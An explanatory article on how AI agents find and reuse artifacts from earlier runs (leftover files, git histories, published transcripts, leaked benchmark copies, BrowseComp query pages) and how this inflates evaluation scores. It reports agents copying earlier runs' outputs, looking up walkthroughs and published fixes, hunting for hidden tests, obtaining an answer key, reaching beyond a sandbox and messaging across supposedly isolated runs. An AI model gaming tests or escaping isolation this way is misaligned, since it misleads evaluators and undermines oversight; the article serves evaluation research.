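# AI Agents That Retrieve Artifacts Left by Earlier Runs of the Same or Related Models

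## How one run's output reaches a later run

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out a task. Developers and researchers run agents many thousands of times to train them, test them and do ordinary work. Some runs leave behind files on shared machines, posts on public websites, or logs that somebody later puts online. A later run of the same model or a related one can find and use this material. Most of the documented cases date from 2025 and 2026. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison (2026) described a case in which agents on a web-research test spent weeks exchanging messages on wikis that anyone can edit. In another case, commercial websites turned agents' search queries into permanent pages, which later agents found.

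Researchers care about such cases partly because they can spoil a test, since an agent that finds the answer has not shown that it can work it out. The cases also raise the question of whether separate copies of a model can end up working together without anyone arranging it.

### Agents, runs and scorers

A run is one attempt at a task. It begins when the software around the model gives it the instructions. The model writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, and then calls a tool, such as a search engine. The tool returns text, the model reads it, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or uses up its budget. The transcript is the record of the whole run, from the instructions through every tool call and result.

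An instance is one running copy of a model. Thousands of instances may share the same weights, the numbers the model acquired in training, but each has only its own context, the text currently available to it. The context is lost when the run ends, and the run does not change the weights. An instance therefore has no built-in memory of what other instances did, and information can pass from one run to another only through something outside the model.

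In a test, a scorer decides whether the run passed. The scorer may be a few lines of code that compare the answer with a key, or a second language model that reads the answer. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, calls the scorer a "grader" and a run a "trial". It advises grading what an agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designer did not foresee. However, a scorer that follows this advice cannot distinguish an answer the agent worked out from one it copied. Someone has to read the transcript to find out, which the guide also recommends.

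Scorers are also used in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. NIST, the US standards agency, warned in November 2025 that models trained this way can learn unintended solutions that earn a high reward, which researchers call reward hacking. Agents that can run code or use the internet have many more such solutions available, including reading another run's answer.

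Evaluators usually place each run in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep it away from other runs and outside systems, but some sandboxes are more closed than others. In *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of software agents over several sessions, the containers held none of the scored benchmark files, but their network connection stayed open because the agent needed it to reach the model. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) kept previous result files out of the agent's workspace but ran the agent's commands on a shared machine. The paper claims only "task-level content isolation" and keeps the raw record of tool calls to check for reads outside the workspace.

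### Why evaluators treat runs as independent

A model that attempts the same task twice may pass once and fail once, so evaluators repeat each task and average the results. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) state the assumption behind this practice, which is that an agent has a fixed probability ρ of passing each task and that N runs are independent, like tosses of a biased coin. If C of the runs pass, C/N estimates ρ with variance ρ(1 − ρ)/N. For a task that an agent passes half the time, 100 runs give a standard error of 5 percentage points and 400 runs give 2.5.

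The same assumption supports pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With independent attempts it equals 1 − (1 − ρ)^k, so an agent that passes one time in five has a pass@5 of about 67 percent. Evaluators allow for dependence when they know of it. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) assumes independent repetitions in computing its standard errors, but it does not count programs that use the same software library as separate observations of it.

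Independent runs can produce similar results. The formulas require only that, once the task is fixed, the result of one run does not influence the result of another. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) examined more than 20 runs on one machine-learning problem and found the same recipe in all of them, under a different invented name each time. A shared model with the same tendencies is enough to explain this, so similarity between two runs is weak evidence of copying.

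Runs are not independent if the agent in one can read what another left behind. Anthropic's guide recommends starting every run in a clean environment, because leftover files, cached data or a shortage of memory can make results correlated. In some internal tests, Anthropic's model Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history, the log of changes to the code, from previous runs. A success copied from an earlier run adds no evidence that the agent can do the task, but the variance formula counts it as a full independent result. This problem arises whether or not the agent broke a rule. According to NIST, a measurement loses its validity when a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood.

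### Five steps from one run to another

For the output of one run to affect another, five things have to happen:

1. A run can write somewhere outside its own context.
2. What it writes, the artifact, persists long enough.
3. Another run can find the artifact.
4. That run recognizes it as relevant to its own task.
5. That run uses it.

In an invented example, a test question asks for the surname of the engineer who rebuilt a certain lighthouse, and identifies the lighthouse only through clues. The evaluator deletes each run's working folder afterwards, but not the download folder, which all the runs share so that no file has to be downloaded twice. On Monday, a run works through the clues and saves its notes in the download folder as lighthouse_notes.txt. They contain the question, two engineers it has ruled out and the name Halloran. On Tuesday, another run gets the same question and lists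 the folder to see whether an old map is already there. It sees the notes file, opens it, finds its own question word for word, and answers "Halloran" without looking at the map. The scorer passes both runs. If Monday's answer had been wrong, Tuesday's run would have given the same wrong answer.

A small change at any step could have kept Tuesday's run from using Monday's notes. If the folder had been read-only, Monday's run could not have saved them, and a nightly clean-up would have deleted them. If they had been saved under a random name among 40,000 other files, Tuesday's run would probably have missed them. If they had not included the text of the question, it might not have connected them with its task.

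Use is the hardest step to establish. Tuesday's run might have worked out the name from the map before it opened the notes. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar real case. An agent found the years 1988-96 in independent sources. Later in the same run, it searched for the exact wording of the test question, got back a dataset record with the answer "1988-96", and gave those years as its own answer. We can tell from the transcript that the agent saw the recorded answer, but not whether seeing it made any difference.

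Garikaparthi and colleagues saw all five steps in one transcript. In their benchmark, an agent gets the code and data behind a recent machine-learning paper, without the paper's own method, and has to beat the older methods. On a task about explaining predictions from time series, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code could not generate some synthetic data it needed. It searched the disk for a folder with the right name and found five, all from earlier runs. It wrote that it would try the existing folder "if it exists from the previous run", and copied about 6 megabytes of precomputed scores and features into its workspace. There is little doubt that it used the earlier runs' files, since it turned to the folders only after its own attempt had failed. The researchers called this unambiguous cheating. They found it while setting up the benchmark and fixed the problem before the final runs.

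### Traces, messages and published records

The folders in that case were traces, by-products of the earlier runs' work that weren't meant for any reader. Evaluators cause many traces. ResearchGym gives every agent a workspace under git and encourages it to save its progress there regularly. This helps researchers follow the work, but it also produces the kind of history that Claude exploited in Anthropic's tests. The "clean-room" test in *AgenticECO* (2026), a study of agents that make late changes to chip designs, removes git metadata, old sessions, local memories, plugins and the output of previous methods, among other things, before a run.

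A message is an artifact with an intended reader, such as an answer or a request for help that an agent posts where it expects other agents to look, as on the wikis. It may be impossible to tell from the artifact alone whether it is a message or a trace. Monday's lighthouse notes would look the same whether the agent wrote them for its own use or for whoever came next, and often the only way to tell is to read the chain of thought. The distinction doesn't affect the test score. It matters more when judging whether agents are coordinating, although coordination doesn't require messages. Ants coordinate through scent trails without addressing anyone, a mechanism that biologists call stigmergy.

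Researchers sometimes publish a run's transcripts so that others can check and build on their work, and later runs can then find them. Garikaparthi and colleagues released all of their transcripts. Pang and colleagues found agents reading such records in the middle of a test. One agent guessed that a page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, might contain its puzzle. The page held the logs of an earlier evaluation, including a previous solver's final answer, "University of Aberdeen", and a mark showing that it was correct. Another agent opened a file on the code-hosting site GitHub that contained a different model's entire search for the answer to the same question. Such a record includes the queries, evidence and intermediate reasoning as well as the answer.

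An agent's search may return either an earlier run's output or an answer key written by a benchmark's designers. Both cases are usually called search-time contamination. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) defines this as a failure in which an agent's retrieval step returns web content that reveals answers and that derives from the test set or closely overlaps with it. Because the definition is limited to web content, the term does not cover files in a folder on a shared disk.

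### Who wrote it and who reads it

A run can also read notes it wrote earlier. When a long task approaches the limit of a model's context, a feature offered by Anthropic can clear old tool results while leaving notes in a separate directory. In some tests, an agent that reaches its turn limit loses its whole context and starts again on the same question. Pang and colleagues allow up to four such restarts on BrowseComp, a test of hard web-search questions, and their larger model's accuracy rises from 54.5 percent on the first attempt to 61.6 percent with restarts. Their mathematical analysis treats the fresh attempts as independent, given the task. If a file of notes survived a restart, the attempts would no longer be independent, and the agent would find notes it did not remember writing.

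Parallel runs can answer each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes parallel runs of two OpenAI models that read each other's messages although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. A later run can read what an earlier one left but cannot ask it anything, as in ResearchGym and in Anthropic's git histories.

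The writer and reader may also be different but related models, such as two versions from one developer, and they may run in parallel or months apart. Being related probably helps the reader find and recognize an artifact, because related models are likely to use similar search terms and file names. It is not necessary, though. Two of the five folders that Claude Code found carry the label "ext", which in ResearchGym usually marks extended runs of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, so the reader and at least some of the writers may have come from rival companies. On the public web, outsiders often cannot identify the writer. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers who trace suspected agent activity can read the posts but cannot tell who was running the agents.

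### Memory files, agent teams and training data

Developers also connect runs on purpose. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets Claude create, read, update and delete files in a directory that persists between sessions. With Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, several agents can share one store. Permissions can, for example, let them all read a company-wide file but not change it, and the system keeps audit logs. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a feature in which a lead agent gives parts of a job to other agents that work in parallel.

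All five steps occur in these products as well, but here a developer opened the channel, knows that it exists and can inspect what passes through it. A test score then describes the agent together with its memory or its team. That is fair if the evaluator meant to measure the combination, but it can mislead in a comparison. *AgenticECO* gives its single-agent baseline no experience of earlier repairs, and notes that a proper causal study would have to equalize experience between the methods or vary it separately. It also includes "local memories" on its list of things to remove, because a memory file that is legitimate in daily work contaminates a test that assumes a fresh start.

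Old output can also reach a new model if developers include it in training data. The model then carries the information in its weights, so the agent doesn't have to retrieve it. Pang and colleagues call this internal leakage, and they call the retrieval of answers external leakage. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) similarly distinguishes contamination before an evaluation from contamination during it. Retrieval normally leaves a tool call in the transcript, but a memorized answer may leave no sign. Retrieved artifacts can also be more recent, even minutes old, because training data ends before the model's release.

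The two routes need different defenses. Garikaparthi and colleagues chose papers from 2025, which were unlikely to be in the models' training data, and blocked 160 web addresses related to those papers. Neither precaution stops an agent from reading an earlier run's folder on the same disk. Reinforcement learning can also connect the two routes. If a training run earns a reward by reading another run's answer, the update may strengthen the habit of looking for such answers, and that habit can persist after the file is deleted.

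## Benchmark answers found by search: how much scores change

Most studies of search-time contamination measure the effect of material that people put online, such as copies of test datasets, exam-preparation pages, competition walkthroughs and bug fixes. Very few have measured the effect of answers left by other agents, so studies of human-posted material are the best evidence of how much a found answer can raise a score.

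How much an agent's score rises depends on how many answers it finds and how many of those questions it would have got right anyway. Suppose an agent finds the answers to 10 percent of a benchmark's questions and would have got half of those right without them. Its score then rises by at most 5 percentage points. If it would have got them all right, its score doesn't rise.

### Copies of test sets on Hugging Face

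*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term in its title. The researchers, from the evaluation company Scale AI, gave three tests to three of Perplexity's search agents. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-written questions from over a hundred fields, SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. The researchers logged the address of every source the agents retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if an address contained both "huggingface" and the name of the test. By this count, the agents found copies of about 3.4 percent of the HLE questions, about 1 percent of the SimpleQA questions and between 1.9 and 4.2 percent of the GPQA questions.

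People had uploaded these copies. The official HLE and GPQA datasets on Hugging Face are gated, so users have to request access, but anyone with access can upload the data again without a gate. Some users had also removed the canary string, a marker that helps developers keep a test out of their training data. In one HLE transcript, the agent worked out a wrong answer, compared it with the answer in an ungated copy, and submitted the copy's answer instead.

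Agents might simply be more likely to find copies of easy questions. To check this, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran the contaminated questions. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15 percent. NIST's *Background* page on cheating cites this figure as if it applied to the models' overall performance. Because only about 3 percent of the questions were contaminated, the effect on a whole test was closer to half a percentage point. Even a small effect can matter on HLE. Han and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o3 led its o4-mini there by only 2.2 percent.

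The address check would have flagged a Hugging Face page about an athlete, because "athlete" contains "hle", and it missed every copy on other sites. The researchers therefore also limited the search to pages dated before each test's release. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell, so later pages had probably helped, although some of those pages may have been ordinary new sources rather than copies of the test. GPQA scores barely changed even without any search, which suggests that the models could answer most of those questions from memory.

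Agents differ widely in how often they find such material. Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. In 2026, Pang and colleagues audited five open-source agents on BrowseComp. The researchers searched the transcripts for suspicious queries and addresses, then used a language model to judge whether the returned text closely matched the question. They also measured the agents' accuracy with and without blocking known sources of leaks, including Hugging Face datasets and GitHub repositories.

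| Agent | Runs with leakage (%) | Accuracy on those runs, no blocks (%) | Accuracy on those runs, with blocks (%) | Drop in overall score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1 | 77.8 | 51.9 | 0.5 |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3 | 81.0 | 76.2 | 0.1 |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8 | 86.9 | 75.4 | 0.6 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3 | 89.1 | 62.2 | 2.7 |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2 | 91.6 | 46.5 | 5.1 |

Agents-A1's score fell the most because it often found answers and did badly on the same questions without them. Its overall score dropped from 63.4 to 58.3 percent, from above Pang and colleagues' own model, at 61.6 percent, to below it. The drops may slightly overstate the effect of leaks, since the blocks also removed legitimate sources on the same sites.

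An agent can find the official answer and still fail the question. In one transcript, an agent opened a GitHub discussion that corrected the spelling of a BrowseComp answer to "Tobias Smollett". The agent repeated the correction in its reasoning, but the scorer still marked its final answer wrong. The published excerpt doesn't show why.

### Medical exam questions

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, published in June 2026, checked the content of pages because a page with a benchmark's name in its address may not contain any answers. It distinguished between a search result that only points to a benchmark or a site hosting benchmark material, a page that contains the question, and a page that contains both the question and its answer. A language model judged whether the answer was present. On one test that people had also labeled, the model found 83 percent of the cases and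 raised no false alarms.

The researchers ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent retrieved both the question and the answer for 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24 percent. On the other five sets, the share ranged from about 1 to 8 percent. Here too, people had posted the material, on exam-preparation websites, forums and data repositories. In one case, the agent found the answer on Chegg, a homework-help site, and dropped its own reasoning.

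The effect of these pages on the score is harder to measure. The researchers compared the agent's tentative answers just before and just after it retrieved a page with the answer, counting a turn without a tentative answer as wrong. On MedMCQA, accuracy rose from 19 to 79 percent, but the scoring rule makes the first figure much lower than the agent's actual ability. Without search, the agent scored 72 percent on the whole test.

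They also used survival analysis, a method from medicine, to estimate how quickly an agent reached its first correct tentative answer. Once the agent had retrieved a page with the answer, its chance of doing so at each turn was 2.2 to 8.9 times as high, depending on the test. Search results that only pointed to benchmark material had no such benefit. On five of the six tests, they were associated with slower progress, perhaps because such results tend to turn up when an agent is stuck.

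According to the paper, contamination can inflate performance by up to 4 percent. This figure comes from 149 HLE questions in biology and chemistry, and I would treat it with caution.

The score change appears to be the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions, 24.8 percent, and its score on the 77 questions for which no benchmark-related address came up, 20.8 percent. That comparison assumes both groups of questions are equally hard. The agent retrieved explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which can add at most 2 points.

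Google's Gemini Deep Research found many more answers, but its score changed little. It visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a test based on US medical licensing exams. It scored 99 percent with search and 97 percent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Answers the model already knows

Gemini could answer nearly all of those questions from memory, so search had little to add. The same problem affects BrowseComp, although its designers meant it to require long searches. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six models on BrowseComp questions without any tools. The models answered between 20.4 and 44.5 percent of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. Pang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28 percent of BrowseComp directly, while a group of smaller open models averaged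 1.5 percent.

An agent that already suspects the answer can use search to confirm it. To see how common this is, *LiveBrowseComp* traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. More than half of the queries drew on something from the model's own reasoning rather than on a page it had retrieved. The paper also tested the agents on a fixed collection of documents from which everything supporting the correct answers had been removed. Average accuracy over four attempts was 6.2 percent, compared with 26.1 percent for the same models without search. The failed searches apparently drew the agents away from correct guesses. However, some of the remaining documents looked relevant but were not, so the agents faced misleading evidence as well as missing evidence.

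To limit how much models could answer from memory, the researchers had people write 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. One question starts from a software vulnerability disclosed in 2026 and asks for the year of a related flaw in an email marketing tool. Without tools, every model scored below 2 percent. With search, the 11 models scored between 28.0 and 43.2 percent, compared with 51.4 to 77.3 percent on BrowseComp. GLM 5.1 fell by 34 points, while DeepSeek v3.2 fell by only 14 and overtook it. The new questions were about as hard for people, who solved 31 percent of them and 30 percent of the BrowseComp questions.

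*LiveBrowseComp* attributes the drop to the loss of memorized knowledge. But new questions also have no copies, answer keys or old transcripts online, so the drop includes any effect of contamination. Judging by the agents that Pang and colleagues audited, contamination probably accounts for only a few points of the drop. The new questions may also become contaminated over time, since the dataset is on Hugging Face.

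### Walkthroughs and bug fixes

Agents that write code can look up solutions too. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a late 2025 post by Hamin and Edelman, describes a review of old test logs at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A language model searched the logs for cheating, and people checked each successful case it found.

One of the tests was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from past competitions. In each puzzle, the agent has to find a secret string called the flag. Competitors and organizers often post walkthroughs after a competition. CAISI found three instances in which GPT-5 used walkthroughs to solve a puzzle, one in which o3 did, and none for the other models. In one transcript, GPT-5 downloaded walkthroughs, searched them for "HTB", which matches the format of the flag, and submitted the result.

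The review also covered SWE-bench Verified, in which agents try to fix past bugs in open-source software. The projects have since fixed these bugs, so newer versions of the code contain the solutions. CAISI had left internet access on so that agents could install the software they needed. In two instances over 498 tasks, o3 used this access to read the newer code and then passed. CAISI concluded that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its tests, though its tool may have missed some cases.

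Later audits of Cybench found much more cheating. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, cite an April 2026 audit that found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4 percent). In their own study, they gave 22 models web-search tools and 23 Cybench puzzles, with no instruction about cheating. Of the 210 passes, 78 (37 percent) involved cheating. The models mostly searched for published solutions that, again, people had posted. The UK AI Security Institute has also reported that every model it tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks attempted it.

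These results differ partly because the studies count different things. CAISI counted successful solutions that used material found online. Kouremetis and colleagues also counted a pass as cheated if the agent had searched for the puzzle by name, even if it found no solution. They also tested newer models and gave them search tools directly.

Cheating appears to have raised the pass rate by less than Kouremetis and colleagues estimate. They attribute to cheating the whole 15-point gap between the overall pass rate of 41.5 percent and the rate of 26.1 percent for passes without cheating. But when they warned the models that cheating would mean automatic failure, cheated passes fell from 78 to 11, while total passes fell only from 210 to 185, a drop of about 5 points to 36.6 percent. Without any instruction, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles, 11 of them with cheating. Under a milder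 instruction not to cheat, it passed 20, all without cheating, so it evidently could solve most of these puzzles without looking anything up. The comparison is rough, because each model tried each puzzle only once per condition.

The highest share of retrieved solutions comes from SWE-bench Pro, another test built from real bugs. Jain's June 2026 post for the coding-tool company Cursor, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, described an audit of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8. A second model, which read each transcript without knowing whether the run had passed, judged that 63 percent of the successful fixes were retrieved rather than worked out. In 57 percent of all runs, the agent found the project's own fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9 percent, it took the fix from the git history that came with the task. The projects' developers had left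 this material in the normal course of their work.

Jain then removed the git history and cut off internet access, except for downloads from approved package registries. Scores fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 74.7 to 54.0 percent for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point. Cursor competes with Anthropic's coding products, but Composer 2.5 had the largest drop in the study.

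The two results for Claude Opus 4.8 imply that it could have written most of the retrieved fixes itself. If it had been unable to write any of them, its score would have fallen to about 32 percent. It fell only to 73 percent, which implies that the model could solve roughly three quarters of those tasks without the published fix. Some of the 14-point drop may also come from losing access to online documentation, which programmers can normally use.

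*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested coding models in an environment where the solution could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to recover it, mostly on the hardest problems. The models searched the git history, then the files in which git stores its data, and then the whole file system for a newer copy of the code or for hidden tests. On a shared machine, such a search could also find files from an earlier run, as happened in ResearchGym.

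### Answers left by other models

None of these studies separately measures how much a score changed because an agent found another model's work. Pang and colleagues come closest, with excerpts from nine transcripts that contain leaked answers. Three of the excerpts involve an earlier solver. One involves the evaluation log with the answer "University of Aberdeen", and another involves the record of another model's search on GitHub. In the third, an agent suspected that its question came from a benchmark and opened a research paper that discussed it. The paper gave the correct answer, "Copper", and described how an earlier solver had reached it on a second attempt.

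Pang and colleagues chose these transcripts as illustrations, so the proportion of leaks that came from other solvers, a third, may not hold for leaks in general. They also caution that the examples do not show how much leaks changed overall accuracy. For the five agents they audited on BrowseComp, all detected leaks, from both people and models, added between 0.1 and 5.1 points, which gives a rough upper limit for the effect of leaks from other models. Those leaks could account for anywhere from almost none to most of the increase.

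The effect of finding an answer key may also not predict the effect of finding another model's answer. A key is nearly always right, but an earlier run may have been wrong, and an agent that copies the mistake can lose a point it would otherwise have earned. But a full transcript can help more than a bare answer, because it lists sources the agent can check.

Two of these studies have added to the transcripts online. Han and colleagues put their complete logs on Hugging Face, and Gui released the coding models' transcripts there. Han and colleagues warn that published search logs can spread test data beyond its original source.

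## BrowseComp: search queries that became web pages

A run's output can reach the public web even if nobody publishes its transcript. In March 2026, after evaluating its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described how this happens on BrowseComp, the test of hard web-search questions that Pang and colleagues audited. Some online shops create a lasting web page for every search a visitor makes, including searches by AI agents. Agents that later worked on the same question came across pages whose titles and addresses were earlier agents' queries.

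### Why BrowseComp produces so many queries

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but short and easy to check. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) describes how people wrote them. The writer picked a person, place or thing, then chose a set of properties that together fit nothing else. One question asks for a short-lived 1990s TV series with one cast member who was born in Tennessee, another who had immigrated from the Caribbean, and a third whose father had worked in law enforcement for over 30 years. The writers also checked that another person could not find the answer within ten minutes and that the AI models of early 2025 failed to find it.

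No single search is likely to answer such a question. An agent has to look up the properties separately or in combination, guess a candidate and check whether it fits. When the test came out, most systems scored below 10 percent and the best about 50 percent. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 scored above 80 percent, partly by searching for longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that a limit of 10 million tokens (short pieces of text) per question worked much better on very hard questions than a limit of 1 million. In its best single-agent setup, the agent used an average of 1.11 million. A run that long can send many queries, any of which could leave a trace.

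### From a query to a page that others can find

*Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's example of an agent trying to find the date of a blog post. The agent's query began "anonymous 8th grade first blog post exact date" and later mentioned October 2006, an anxiety attack and watching *The Ring*. A shop's website had no matching products, but it created a page for the query and put the agent's words, joined by underscores, in the page's address. Anthropic guesses that shops do this to attract people who search the web for long, unusual phrases.

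The page looked normal to other software because it had a valid title and the server returned status code 200, which means the page loaded successfully. A 404 code would have marked it as missing, and search engines generally leave missing pages out of their results.

A search engine then had to add the page to its index. PPC Land's *Google drops 2007 rule requiring blocked internal search pages* (2026) cites John Mueller of Google's search team, who explained that Google's crawler, the program that collects pages for the index, treats a link to a website's search feature like any other link and fetches the page. In 2007, Google began telling website owners to block such pages from its crawler. Google has since dropped that requirement from its policies, although Mueller still recommends blocking them.

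Spammers have long exploited the same weakness. *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) reports about 13.3 million cases in which someone had inserted an advertisement for illegal goods or services into an address on a legitimate website. Many websites copy text from the address onto the page. On YouTube, for example, a search term becomes the page's title even if the search finds no videos. The spammers then spread links to these addresses so that search engines would index them. This step was probably unnecessary for the agents' queries, because a shop that wants visitors from search engines has a reason to link to the pages itself.

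In the last step, another agent searches for the answer to the same BrowseComp question. The question limits the sensible ways to search, so the agent's query is likely to resemble the earlier one. The shop's page then matches the new query almost word for word, while few genuine pages do. Wu and colleagues found that long, unusual but innocent search terms were among those likely to bring up the spam pages, and BrowseComp queries are often long and unusual. Allabadi and colleagues got results in a different order each time they submitted the same query, so by chance one run may see a query page that another misses.

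An agent normally sends its query to a search engine, and neither the system card nor the LessWrong post explains how the query reached a shop's website. The agent may have searched the shop's website directly, or put together the address of a search page and opened it.

If agents put the addresses together themselves, evaluators could prevent it by restricting which addresses agents can open. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its later models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a tool, used on Humanity's Last Exam, that opens only web addresses that have already appeared in the run, for example in search results. An agent limited to this tool could not create a new query page by writing its address. Anthropic introduced the tool for a different reason, after finding that a model could use outside web services to run code beyond its sandbox.

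### What a later agent can learn from the page

A query page can show how an earlier agent divided up the question. In the example, the agent was looking for the exact date of a blogger's first post, which may have been only one part of its task. Only a reader who knows the question can tell whether "October 2006" came from it or was the agent's own guess, so a later agent working on the same question can identify which details the earlier agent added.

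Some queries may also contain a possible answer, since agents search to check their guesses. An agent working on the TV question might enter the title of a series together with "actor born in Tennessee". Such queries are probably common, because *LiveBrowseComp* found that more than half of the agents' queries drew on something from the model's own reasoning.

Even then, the page does not show whether the guess was right. It leaves out the sources the agent read, the agent's reasoning and final answer, and the scorer's verdict. The evaluation logs that Pang and colleagues' agents found were far more useful.

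A query page could mislead an agent. If an earlier agent searched for a wrong candidate, a page title may now contain the candidate's name alongside details from the question. A later agent that sees only the title in its search results might mistake it for independent support for that candidate.

At least one agent avoided this mistake. A comment under the LessWrong post quotes its conclusion that "Multiple AI agents have previously searched for this same puzzle". The agent correctly added that earlier agents had left "cached query trails" on commercial websites and that the pages were not real matches for its search.

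This case clearly shows the first four of the five steps from one run to another. The earlier agents' queries became pages, the pages lasted, and a later agent found them and recognized their connection to its task. The evidence for the fifth step, use, is much weaker. The agent's comment suggests that it dismissed the pages as evidence about the answer. It might still have used them to decide where to search next, for instance by avoiding an approach that others had evidently tried, but the quotation does not show this.

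Another reader of the post also asked how an agent could benefit from knowing that another agent had made the same search. The reply suggested that agents could take the earlier search into account, but left open whether they could use it to converge on a common approach. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents?* compares the pages to ants' scent trails, but also says that Anthropic's account isn't detailed enough to show whether agents that saw the pages converged on the same searches faster.

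The author also suspects that seeing such pages makes an agent more certain that it is being tested. This is plausible, since few people would ask a shop about an anonymous eighth grader's blog. A trail of similar queries also suggests that many others have had the same strange question, which is typical of a benchmark. However, the post includes no transcript showing this effect.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* provides some indirect evidence, from medical questions, on whether partial information helps. On MedMCQA, the agent scored 97.5 percent on one group of questions for which it had found the answer. It scored 61.7 percent on the 115 questions for which it found the wording or context but no answer, and 84.4 percent on questions for which its searches turned up only addresses related to a benchmark. Finding the wording probably did not make the agent worse, since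 these may have been harder questions, but the scores are not evidence that it helped much either. A BrowseComp query page may be more useful than a copy of the question, because it can include an earlier agent's guess.

### Leaked answers and the corrected scores

No source measures how much the query pages changed any score. Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp scores for Opus 4.6 on March 6, 2026, but because of a different problem. An improved check of the transcripts had found more runs that reached the right answer in an unintended way, such as by finding a leaked answer in a search. A query page that contains no answer could not produce such a solution by itself.

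Anthropic reported scores for a single agent and for a multi-agent setup, in which a lead agent without search tools divided each question among other agents that searched the web and ran code. In the multi-agent setup, the improved check flagged 11 questions. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and reran these questions. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, so the score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 percent.

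In the single-agent setup, the check found three unintended solutions that its earlier version had missed. Anthropic marked them wrong without rerunning the questions, which lowered the score from 83.97 to 83.73 percent. It rechecked only the best-scoring version of this setup, so the scores with lower token limits may still include unintended solutions.

Each correction lowered the score by three correct answers out of 1,266, or 0.24 percentage points, but Anthropic used a different method for each setup. The multi-agent score would have been 85.94 percent if Anthropic had marked all 11 flagged answers wrong. If it had rerun the three single-agent questions, one or more of the answers might have been correct. These choices have little effect on the comparison between the setups, whose scores differ by 2.8 points. The standard error of a score near 85 percent on 1,266 questions is about 1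 point.

The model could find most of the 11 flagged answers without the leak, as with the bug fixes that Claude Opus 4.8 copied on SWE-bench Pro.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that in two runs of the multi-agent setup, the model inferred that it was taking a test and obtained the answer key. That key came from the benchmark's designers, so this finding is separate from the pages that other agents' queries left.

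The Decoder also gives rates of 0.87 percent for the multi-agent setup and 0.24 percent for the single agent, which match the 11 and 3 flagged cases. These rates suggest that a team of agents reaches unintended solutions more than three times as often as a single agent, perhaps because the team searches more widely. But the comparison may be unfair, because the single-agent count includes only cases that the earlier check had missed.

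Leaked answers can also affect a model before it searches. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that some BrowseComp answers had spread online and probably entered the training data of its model Claude Mythos Preview. Without tools or extended reasoning, the model answered 24.0 percent of the questions correctly. Some of these responses were long and worked through the clues, so Anthropic also examined the responses of up to 5,000 tokens separately, and 15.1 percent of those were correct. Anthropic considers 15.1 percent a better upper limit on how much the model had memorized.

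### Whether the pages will keep accumulating

The LessWrong post warns that the problem will get worse with time, perhaps irreversibly, because every evaluation can add more pages. Researchers still run BrowseComp on the live web. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (June 2026) tested three models on it with a commercial search service and a tool for opening web pages. Any of the models' queries that reached one of these shops could have left a new page, and the page would not identify the model that made the search.

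Other developments may slow the growth. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview scored 86.9 percent on BrowseComp while using about a fifth as many tokens per question as Opus 4.6, so it may also have made fewer searches. Anthropic judged the test to be close to saturation, with little room left for higher scores. Its September 2026 system card lists other web search tests but not BrowseComp.

The existing pages may not be permanent either. A website's owner can block its search pages from crawlers, and Google tries to give such pages less attention once it detects the pattern, though Mueller warned that this can take a while, according to PPC Land. Search engines can also clean up on a large scale. Wu and colleagues reported the spam pages to four search engines. Bing acknowledged the problem, and the researchers found far fewer of the pages there in November 2023 than a year earlier.

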